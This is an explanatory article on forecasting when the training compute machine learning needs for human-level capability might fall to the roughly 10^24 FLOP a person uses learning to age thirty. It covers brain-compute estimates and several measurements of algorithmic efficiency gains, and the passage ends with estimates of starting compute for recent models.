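# Extrapolating measured algorithmic progress to brain-level learning efficiency

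## A human lifetime of learning compared with a training run

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Better methods and better data both contribute to it. Estimates of the brain's processing power suggest that a person uses roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations in learning between birth and age thirty. Forecasters of artificial intelligence ask when the computation needed for a given performance, if it keeps falling, will reach that amount, because the gap between the two is one measure of how much machines could still gain from better software alone, on existing chips.

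### Units and terms

The unit of computation here is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. It is easily confused with FLOP/s, operations per second, which is a speed. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of the V100, a graphics processor that then cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. At that speed, it would perform nearly 10^19 FLOP in a day and take about 300 years to reach 10^24. Forecasters count such large quantities in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so four orders of magnitude are a factor of 10,000.

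Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until it performs well. Running the finished model once takes far less compute. For example, ResNet-152, which sorts images into categories, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

For a given method, a model's error falls in a fairly regular way as its size, data and training compute grow, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this pattern. In the simplest case, error is proportional to C^(−b), where C is training compute and b is a small positive number. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining error by about 11 percent. Researchers can also solve the formula for the compute needed to reach a target error. A better method lowers the whole curve of error against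 compute, so it reaches the same error with less compute.

The halving time is how long it takes for the compute a task requires to fall by half. With a halving time of h years, a task that takes C₀ FLOP today takes C₀ × 2^(−t/h) FLOP after t years. If h is one year, a model that needs 1,000 units of compute now would need 500 next year and about one unit after ten years. A tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings.

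Forecasters often combine training compute and efficiency gains into one figure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on a well-known forecast, explains it as the available computation adjusted for how efficiently developers can use it. If today's methods were a hundred times as efficient as those of 2020, a run of 10^25 FLOP today would count as 10^27 effective FLOP in 2020 terms. The factor of a hundred is the compute-equivalent gain, or how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one.

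All of this concerns compute efficiency, the performance a model reaches per FLOP of training. Data efficiency is performance per training example, and a learner can be good at one and very bad at the other. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates that AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used about 10^23 FLOP in training and had 10,000 human lifetimes of experience with the game. That is a tenth of the usual estimate for the computation in a person's learning. AlphaStar used so little because its network was small: each second of play took roughly 10^10 FLOP, compared with a common estimate of 10^15 for a second of human brain activity. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens (fragments of words), which Cotra converts to about a hundred lifetimes of reading. The fact that people learn from far fewer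 examples than machines do therefore does not settle which of them uses more computation.

AlphaStar also shows why the 10^24 figure means little unless we also say what was learned. Its training used less compute than the human figure, but it could play only one game.

### From neurons to 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might do what people do. He consulted more than thirty experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task the brain performs.

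Carlsmith puts most weight on an estimate built up from the signals between neurons, which he summarizes in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions at which one neuron influences another. A neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, which is lower than many earlier estimates assumed, and each firing sends a signal through its synapses. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals through synapses per second. A simple model of what one signal does to the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated, so the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The same total also allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons. The upper end is enough for a more detailed model of when a neuron fires than he expects many computational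 neuroscientists to think necessary.

His other methods are rougher. One takes the computation that computers need to partly imitate a piece of the nervous system, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. Another compares communication within the brain with communication within supercomputers. The last uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, to estimate how many ordinary FLOP/s an ideal computer could perform on the brain's 20 watts.

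Multiplying any of these speeds by the time spent learning gives a total budget for that learning. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, usually rounded to 10^9. The table gives Carlsmith's figures and the resulting budgets.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s | Over 10^9 seconds (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^22 to 10^26 |
| Retina as a detector of edges and motion, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^15 | 10^21 to 10^24 |
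| Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 | 10^25 to 10^29 |
| Visual cortex, high-end version | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Brain traffic compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Energy limit for ordinary FLOP | 7 × 10^21 | 7 × 10^30 |

Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. The first figure yields the usual lifetime budget of 10^24 FLOP. His range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s yields 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and 10^21 FLOP/s yields 10^30 FLOP. He warns that these are back-of-the-envelope calculations in a field without a consensus, and that he is not a neuroscientist.

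Nearly all the uncertainty in the budget comes from the speed of the brain, and the length of the lifetime matters little by comparison. Cotra, who did this multiplication in her own forecast, used 32 years as the time an intelligent person takes to reach peak productivity. She remarks that counting from conception would make no material difference. Counting only to age eighteen would reduce the total by less than half.

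### What the budget stands for

Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of how much compute would be enough to match the brain's task performance with the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. He denies that it measures what neurons do, and the estimate doesn't depend on the brain performing operations that resemble FLOP.

He compares this to planning a brick bridge over a river when you know of one existing bridge. Counting its bricks, or working out how many bricks could replace its steel, shows that a certain number is enough, but not how many fewer a cleverer design would need. And if the existing bridge is steel, no single number of bricks is "equivalent" to it.

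The estimate could be far too high. Carlsmith imagines applying his main method to a computer chip that nobody understands. A V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second, so an investigator who allowed one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip's real capacity is about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high because the investigator counted parts at too fine a level. Something similar may happen with brains, since neurons are noisy and many of them seem to carry the same information. The estimate could also be too low. Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Present models may leave out important processes inside cells. Carlsmith finds the arguments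 for lower numbers stronger, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary.

In a forecast based on training efficiency, a lower estimate of the compute a person uses to learn means a later date, because the machine's training compute must fall to that level. If a person learns with only 10^22 FLOP, people are more efficient learners than the usual figure implies, and the machine's training compute must fall by two more orders of magnitude. In older forecasts, which asked when computers would match the brain's raw speed, a lower estimate for the brain meant an earlier date.

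Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to run a system that is already as capable as a person. He did not try to estimate the computation needed to produce one. Multiplying his figure by the time a person spends learning is still sensible, because a brain learns while it runs and he counted the ability to learn new things among the tasks the system must perform. A machine that did the same at 10^15 FLOP/s would use 10^24 FLOP in thirty years, provided that it began with whatever a newborn brain inherits from evolution.

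Cotra doubted that engineers would find such a machine soon. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning systems that would raise economic growth roughly tenfold, and she considered several guesses about the training compute required. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, summarises one of these guesses, the "lifetime anchor", as the computation that a human brain performs while it matures from birth to age 32. Cotra said she was quite sceptical of it. Even when she assumed it was the best guide, she raised the central estimate by about three orders of magnitude, a choice she described as somewhat arbitrary.

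One reason was that existing models already needed many lifetimes of data. Another was that researchers might have to use compute to supply what babies are born with. She also drew on a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions tended to be three to five orders of magnitude worse on manufacturing cost, but only one to three worse on energy use, and she thought a lifetime's learning was more like manufacturing than energy use. The objection she pressed hardest was economic. If training compute near the human figure were enough to produce a transformative model, well-funded companies could already have bought it, yet none had produced such a model.

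These are good reasons to doubt that a 2020 model could use 10^24 FLOP to learn what a person learns, but not to reject 10^24 as a yardstick. The brain does learn these things, and we can estimate how much compute it uses to within a few orders of magnitude. Cotra's adjustment is in effect a guess at how much more compute machine learning needed than the brain at the time. A forecast from algorithmic progress tries to estimate the size of that gap and how fast it closes.

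### Less compute or more capability

More efficient training lets a developer either match an existing model with less compute or train a better one with the same compute. If a new method needs a hundredth of the compute of the old one, a developer who used 10^25 FLOP to train a model can now train an equally good one with 10^23 FLOP. Or the developer can use 10^25 FLOP again and get a model that would have needed 10^27 with the old method.

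If a single scaling law holds and the gain is the same at every size, an algorithmic improvement reduces the compute needed to match an old model by the same factor as the compute needed to train a more capable one. A forecaster can then measure the saving on old models and apply it to new ones. If either condition fails, the two savings differ. For example, a technique might save a lot of compute in a large run and almost none in a small one. It would then help a developer who wants more capability, but not one who hoped to reproduce an old model on a small computer.

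*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how far AI systems could speed up their own improvement, distinguishes "upwards" gains, which increase capability at fixed training compute, from "downwards" gains, which reduce the training compute needed for a fixed capability. It suggests that the room for downwards gains could be much smaller. Training a system to have a given skill takes some minimum amount of compute. For example, nobody will train a system with general human abilities on the compute that GPT-4 uses for a single forward pass, the calculation behind one token of its output. Upwards gains face no comparable minimum, although other limits may apply.

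Gains in capability are harder to quantify, because knowing that a model would have cost a hundred times more is not enough to tell how much more useful it is. Forethought estimates how many times developers would have to double the number of copies of an old model to get the same research benefit as doubling their training efficiency and using it to train a more capable model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity about 2.5. Forethought settles on 2, which makes doubling training efficiency worth as much as having four times as many copies. It describes such conversions as speculative, which seems right, since many mediocre researchers may never do what one good researcher does.

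The question of when machines will reach the human budget is about gains downwards, because it asks when training a system to have a fixed set of abilities, those of an educated adult, will need only 10^24 FLOP. A developer with methods that efficient could also use far more compute. A training run of 10^28 FLOP would equal the learning compute of 10,000 human lifetimes. What a system could learn from that much compute is a question about gains upwards, on which the human example gives much less guidance.

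### The inputs of the forecast

The calculation itself needs four inputs: the human budget, the training compute of the model from which the count begins, the halving time, and the limit beyond which better software can no longer help. If the starting model takes C₀ FLOP and a person takes C_H, the time to parity is

t = h × log₂(C₀ / C_H),

on condition that the halving time stays constant and that the limit does not lie above C_H. Should progress stop at some higher cost, parity never comes.

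In what it calls a very toy calculation, Forethought supposes that training an AI system able to take over AI research from people takes 10^28 FLOP, compared with 10^24 for a person. The gap is four orders of magnitude, or a little over thirteen halvings. To allow for uncertainty about both figures, Forethought widens the gap to between two and six orders of magnitude, or about seven to twenty halvings. That range looks too narrow, because Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain produces a spread of two to six even when the machine's training compute is fixed at exactly 10^28, which is also uncertain.

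The count also begins from a system that already has the relevant human abilities. Forethought stipulates that its imagined system matches a human expert at AI research for each FLOP it uses when running. This matters because a halving time describes how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance falls, and reducing that compute does not by itself add an ability the model lacks. For example, if a model translates well but cannot learn a new trade over a year on the job, ten halvings would cut the compute needed to train it by a factor of about a thousand, but it would still be unable to learn the trade.

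Developers could perhaps use algorithmic progress to make models more capable first, until the missing abilities appear, and reduce the compute required afterwards, but the same gain cannot count towards both. If human-level learning would take 10^30 FLOP with present methods, the first two orders of magnitude of progress would only bring it within reach of a 10^28 FLOP training run. Matching the compute of a human lifetime would then take four more.

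## How the fall in required training compute is measured

The halving time in this formula has to be estimated from past models. This is difficult because developers usually improved their methods and enlarged their training runs at the same time, so a better score in a later year reflects both. To separate the two effects, researchers can retrain old and new designs until they reach the same score, and count the operations. They can also fit a scaling law that changes over time to many published results, or put models from different years on a common scale of capability and compare the compute used to reach equal scores. Estimates range from one halving every 16 months to one every two months. Some of that spread is noise, but much of it arises because the methods measure slightly different quantities.

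### Retraining to a fixed target

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made the most direct measurement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They started with AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, and trained a copy of it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to compare classifiers. The correct label was among the copy's five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the test images. They then trained a series of later designs from scratch and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy.

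The compute for each design is the FLOP needed per training image, multiplied by the number of images in one pass through the training set and the number of passes needed to reach the target. EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, needed about 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass, so it used 44 times less compute. GoogLeNet, an earlier successor to AlexNet, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but more than twice as many FLOP per pass, so it used only 4.3 times less compute.

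A 44-fold fall in required compute over seven years is about five and a half halvings. Hernandez and Brown report this rate as one halving every 16 months. Hardware improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period.

This method requires no theory of how accuracy depends on compute, but its result depends on details of the training. Many designs first reached the target on the 31st pass, when the training schedule cut the size of each adjustment to the parameters by a factor of ten. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, the measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four, although the models' final accuracy hardly changed. AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent after 62 of its 90 passes. If its designers had stopped there, the overall gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

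Hernandez and Brown think their figure is probably too low, mainly because they start counting only after some model has reached the target. No earlier system had matched AlexNet's performance. An earlier method might have done so with vastly more compute, but nobody tried, so the figure leaves out AlexNet's own reduction in compute. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to match AlphaGo at the board game Go could easily have taken a thousand times AlphaGo's compute.

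They also measured savings on other tasks. Reaching the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger classifier than AlexNet, took 10 times less compute after four years, a halving time of 17 months. In machine translation, the transformer (the neural-network design behind today's language models) matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a halving time of six months. Compute fell even faster for Go and the video game Dota 2, but over a year or less and mostly through the work of one research group. All of these tasks had attracted heavy investment and seen obvious progress, so the same rate may not hold for tasks where progress has been poor.

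### Fitting a scaling law that shifts with time

Retraining is practical only for designs that someone can rebuild and afford to run. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, relied on published results instead, from a dataset of more than 120 ImageNet classifiers. They assumed that accuracy depends on an effective compute budget C and an effective data budget D:

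accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and D has the same form as C with the number of training images in place of compute. The coefficient α_year is what a year of better methods adds to C, and α_compute is what more compute adds. The halving time h is then the time in which better methods add as much as a doubling of compute would:

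h = ln 2 × α_compute / α_year

The central values were 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year, which give a halving time for required compute of about eight months. Refitting the model to many random resamples of the data gave an average of 8.95 months, with a 95 percent interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. The top of that range is slower than Moore's law. There was no clear trend in the effective amount of data. Its estimated growth was 38 percent a year, but the interval ran from a fall of 47 percent to a rise of 134 percent.

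The method attributes to algorithms any improvement that growth in compute and data doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate technical progress, as the output growth left after accounting for inputs. This remainder also includes any errors in the assumed formula. The paper argues that the usual formula is wrong because algorithmic gains have favoured large training runs.

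For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They began with a scaling law that DeepMind researchers had published in 2022 alongside a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is here the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, and A, B, α and β are constants to be fitted. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to its limited data.

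Ho and colleagues then supposed that each parameter and each token becomes more valuable every year at a constant exponential rate. This adds a time factor to both error terms and produces the augmented scaling law:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. Models published later make smaller errors for the same model size and amount of training data.

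To get a halving time from the fitted law, take the data term first. Doubling the data divides that term by 2^β, and waiting t years divides it by e^(β_year × t). The two are equal when

T_D = (β / β_year) × ln 2

so after T_D years a developer needs half as much data for the same error. The corresponding time for parameters is T_N = (α / α_year) × ln 2. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the savings in parameters and in data multiply, and their rates add:

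1 / T_C = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D

As a hypothetical example, if the parameters needed to reach a given loss halved every 21 months and the data needed halved every 14 months, the compute needed would halve every 8.4 months.

Ho and colleagues collected over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose loss was available on three standard collections of text. They had the size, the amount of training data and the date for 231 of them, and their main analysis used at most three models from any one paper. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted models held out of the fit. The version they preferred sets the irreducible loss, E, to zero because the data could not determine it. In this version, the required training compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to falling by a factor of 2.7 per year, with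 an interval of 1.8 to 6.4.

This estimate is the source of the "three times a year" that forecasters often quote, and it is less certain than its interval suggests. Pooling the ten best versions of the formula barely changes the central estimate of the halving time, at 7.8 months, but widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The abstract of the conference version of *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* gives a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months. The compute needed falls by about a third in a year if the halving time is 22 months, and by a factor of 64 if it is 2 months.

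The method also assumes a constant rate of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.2 (95 percent interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress. When they let the rate change once, at a chosen year, it was usually a little faster afterwards, but the difference was pronounced only when the change was set at 2017. Nine years at their estimated rate would multiply efficiency by about 22,000, but they note that they observed no gain as large as 10,000 in their data.

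Their figure covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that teaches it to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. The formula also cannot separate the effect of better data from the effect of using data better.

### Developers who choose their own compute

The augmented scaling law treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the quality of methods varies between developers, and that each developer chooses how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its methods work, for instance in smaller experiments. If that choice depends on the quality of the methods, the fit will not correctly separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute and data.

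If the developers with the best methods also have the largest datasets, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data, so the estimate of β is too high. Since the rate of progress is β_year / β, the measured rate is then too low. The bias runs the other way if a developer with excellent methods can release the leading model with a modest dataset and sees no reason to pay for more, while a weaker rival uses much more data to make up for its methods. Data then appears less useful than it is, so the estimate of β is too low and the measured rate is too high.

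Whitfill says it is hard to know which of these happens more. His evidence comes from experiments in which researchers kept the method fixed and varied only the model size and the amount of data. They found a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. If selection explained the whole discrepancy, the published rate of progress would be about nine times too high. He calls this very much a first-pass argument, because the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

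He also ran a simulation using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45 percent a year. When the correlation between method quality and dataset size was 0.5, the fit estimated only 16.5 percent a year. When it was −0.5, the fit estimated 93 percent. The size of these errors depends on how much he assumed developers differ, so they are more an illustration of the problem than an estimate of how large it is.

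A ninefold correction to the overall rate would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. That seems too long, because the compute needed for a given quality of translation would then have fallen by less than a third in the three years over which Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold reduction. Translation may have been unusually favourable, but their comparison does not depend on a fitted β. Whitfill's objection still counts against the stated interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which does not account for this bias. Collecting more published results would not remove the bias, so he suggests using experiments that randomly assign compute or methods, or an outside event that changed how much compute developers had without changing their methods.

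### Comparing capability scores

By 2025, the old tests no longer said much about the best models, and newer ones were becoming too easy within a year or two of their release. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and assumed that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

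where each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models took both tests and so reveal which was harder. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, released in 2025, has 2.65.

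The next step relates capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

The number k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Within such a family the methods do not vary, so they cannot be confused with the effect of compute. With k in hand, they worked out b for every other model and measured how fast it rose among the most capable models of the day. It rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

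e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

which is a halving time of a little under five months.

The weakness is k, because only three model families had enough data to estimate it. All three are versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The first Llama family implies that required compute falls by a factor of about 5 a year, Llama 2 about 4, and Llama 3.1 about 20. A lower k means a higher rate, because if extra compute adds little capability, a given improvement in methods is equivalent to a large increase in compute. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1 to 50 times a year, from no progress to a halving roughly every two months. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

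The estimate also depends on which models are followed. A model can be the most capable of its time because its developer spent the most on compute, even if its methods are ordinary. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the highest b, they found that required compute fell about 9-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Their main analysis leaves out distilled models, because their final training runs don't include the compute used for the models that taught them. Including distilled models gave a fall of about 5-fold a year.

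Estimating k with a simple fit to all the models, instead of just twelve, would make algorithmic progress look too slow. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit would attribute too much of the improvement to compute. One remedy is to fit capability to compute and release date together, with a separate coefficient for each. The yearly reduction is then e^(g / k), where g is the gain in capability per year at fixed compute. An informal fit of this kind to the Epoch AI data gives a reduction of about 20 times a year, whether or not distilled models are included. Restricting the fit to models that set a record for compute efficiency when they were released gives about 30, and also excluding distilled models gives about 8. None of these choices is clearly right. The fit also reintroduces Whitfill's problem, because it compares developers who chose their own compute.

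### Catching up with earlier models

The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The analysis uses a simpler calculation, without a scaling law, to measure how fast the training compute needed to match an existing model has fallen. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and takes their scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it picks out every model that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate of progress at that level.

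The average of these slopes, weighted by judgment, is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, required compute falls about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. The median slope gives a 16-fold fall a year, halving about every three months. MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At a rate of 60 times a year, a tenfold fall in required compute would take about seven months, which is close to the actual interval.

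However, the slopes at individual levels vary widely. One is about 2 times a year, another 210, and another 30,000. The steepest is for a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute, but a week is too short for training methods to have improved by an order of magnitude.

One objection is that the developers of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B are reputed to have used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Any trend line that starts from such a model will fall steeply, even if the best methods improve slowly. If so, it would be better to give separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because an average would describe neither.

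The data only partly support this. Without those two models, the weighted average falls from about 57 times a year to 44, and the median stays at 16. Three of the levels have lines that include neither model, and their rates are still between 16 and 26 times a year. So the wasteful starting points do not explain the result, but Grok 3 alone seems to account for most of the change in the average, which is a good reason to prefer the median. Less certain data make the rates even more sensitive to which models are included. Adding models whose compute is largely guesswork, including Grok 4, raises the rate at one level to a meaningless figure of more than 10^16 times a year.

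Other errors also affect the median. Developers may tune newer models to do well on these benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, which replaces some training compute with compute used for each answer, but the calculation counts only training compute. Errors in the compute estimates matter more here than in a method that averages over all models, because the analysis selects whichever model appears to have used the least compute.

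Even allowing for all this, the forecast need not change much. The rate of 20 times a year implied that by 29 September 2026 some developer would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, using about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A more sceptical forecast for the same model was 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a reduction of about 13 times. Both rates are well above the older figure of three times a year, partly because the newer data include gains from training after pre-training.

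### Easy targets and moving frontiers

The measured rate is generally faster for harder targets. Erdil and Besiroglu used their model to calculate halving times for several levels of ImageNet accuracy. The halving time was 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy, 6.7 months at 80 percent, 5.4 months at 84 percent, and under three weeks at 88 percent, which was close to the best results of the time.

Early methods could reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, so a better method saves only a moderate amount. As the target approaches the best performance of the day, the early methods need more and more compute for each further point of accuracy, and beyond some level they may never reach the target. The saving from a newer method then becomes enormous, or undefined if the early methods can't reach the target at all. Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same halving time for AlexNet's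 accuracy as for ResNet-50's, which is consistent with the calculation because both accuracies lie in the range where the halving time hardly changes.

The measured fall also depends on whether the measurement follows the leading models or those that catch up with them. Unlike the leading developer, one who is catching up knows that the target is reachable, can copy published techniques, and may be able to train on the outputs of the model it wants to match. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that training compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period studied, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of only 7.5. In the same dataset, the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Developers also differed by a factor of up to 61 in the compute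 they needed for the same capability. This variation, which Whitfill worries about, is much larger than the shared progress.

The modest levels showed the largest savings here, whereas in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation the savings grew with the difficulty of the target. Erdil and Besiroglu compared the average method of one year with that of another and calculated how much compute each would need for a given accuracy. The 8,000-fold figure compares actual models, so it includes the peculiarities of individual developers and models along with any shared progress. If models reached a level early, developers have also had more time to reach it with little compute.

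The comparison with humans concerns how much less compute could achieve the same capability, so the catch-up rate is closer to what a forecaster needs. But this rate leaves out the compute that went into any stronger model used to help train the lower-compute model.

### Evidence from prices and from 2026

The price of using a model gives another check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of reaching a fixed score has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Cheaper hardware and changes in pricing account for part of this fall. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) adjusted for hardware and looked only at models whose parameters anyone can download. They found that the price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell by a factor of 3.22 per year (90 percent interval 1.54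 to 6.75).

The paper takes this as agreement with the rate for pre-training, since halving every 8.4 months is a 2.7-fold fall each year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the price of using a model can fall while the compute needed to train it rises. Developers can cut running costs by training a smaller model for much longer, and the paper cites an estimate that each tenfold saving in running costs takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute.

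Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how well a model can score with a given amount of pre-training compute, rather than how much compute a given score requires. They used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and fitted a curve near the top of the scores at each level of compute. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models also described newer ones to within two percent. In mathematical reasoning, the attainable score at a given compute kept rising. They do not convert this into a halving time, but a uniform 20-fold or 60-fold yearly reduction in required compute should have raised all six curves, unless scores on the other benchmarks were already near their ceiling.

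Reviews written in 2026 give different figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year based on a 2024 study, roughly the same as the 95 percent interval of Ho and colleagues for pre-training. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The first range is narrower because it rests on one study of pre-training, while the second combines that study with catch-up rates that include everything developers do to a model.

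The table converts the main results to a yearly factor, with the halving time beside it.

| Method | Period | Target | Reduction per year (halving time) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7× (16 months) | None given |
| Scaling law with a time term, Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012 to about 2022 | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5× (9 months) | 3.6 to 25.4 months (95%) |
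| Augmented scaling law, Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss in predicting text | 2.7× (8.4 months) | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%); 2 to 22 months (90%) in the conference version |
| Capability scores, most capable models, Ho and colleagues, 2025 | To 2025 | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6× (4.6 months) | 1× to 50× |
| Capability scores, best training methods, Ho and colleagues, 2025 | To 2025 | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 9× (3.8 months) | 3× to 40× |
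| Joint fit to compute and release date | To 2025 | Epoch AI's capability score | 8× to 30× (4 to 2.4 months) | None given |
| Catching up with earlier models, MIRI | 2023–2025 | Levels of the Artificial Analysis index | 16× to 60× (3 to 2 months) | 2× to 200× (80%) around a forecast of 20× |
| Price of use, adjusted for hardware, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | To 2025 | Score on GPQA Diamond | 3.2× (7 months), for running costs | 1.5× to 6.8× (90%) |

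## Projecting the measured rates to the human budget

With a yearly efficiency factor g = 2^(1/h) in place of the halving time h, the formula for the time to parity becomes

t = log(C₀ / C_H) / log(g)

Here C₀ is the compute needed at the start and C_H is the human budget. With base-ten logarithms, the numerator is the gap in orders of magnitude and the denominator is the number of orders of magnitude gained each year. A 6-fold yearly improvement is 0.78 orders of magnitude, so closing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes a little over five years.

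### Where the count begins

Developers seldom publish the training compute of their leading models, so the starting points are outside estimates. GPT-4, from 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 human lifetimes of learning at the usual budget. Grok 4, from the summer of 2025, may have taken about 5 × 10^26, or 500 lifetimes. Rough estimates for GPT-5, which came out a month later, are closer to 5 × 10^25. The gap to the human budget is 1.3 orders of magnitude for GPT-4, 1.7 for GPT-5 and 2.7 for Grok 4.

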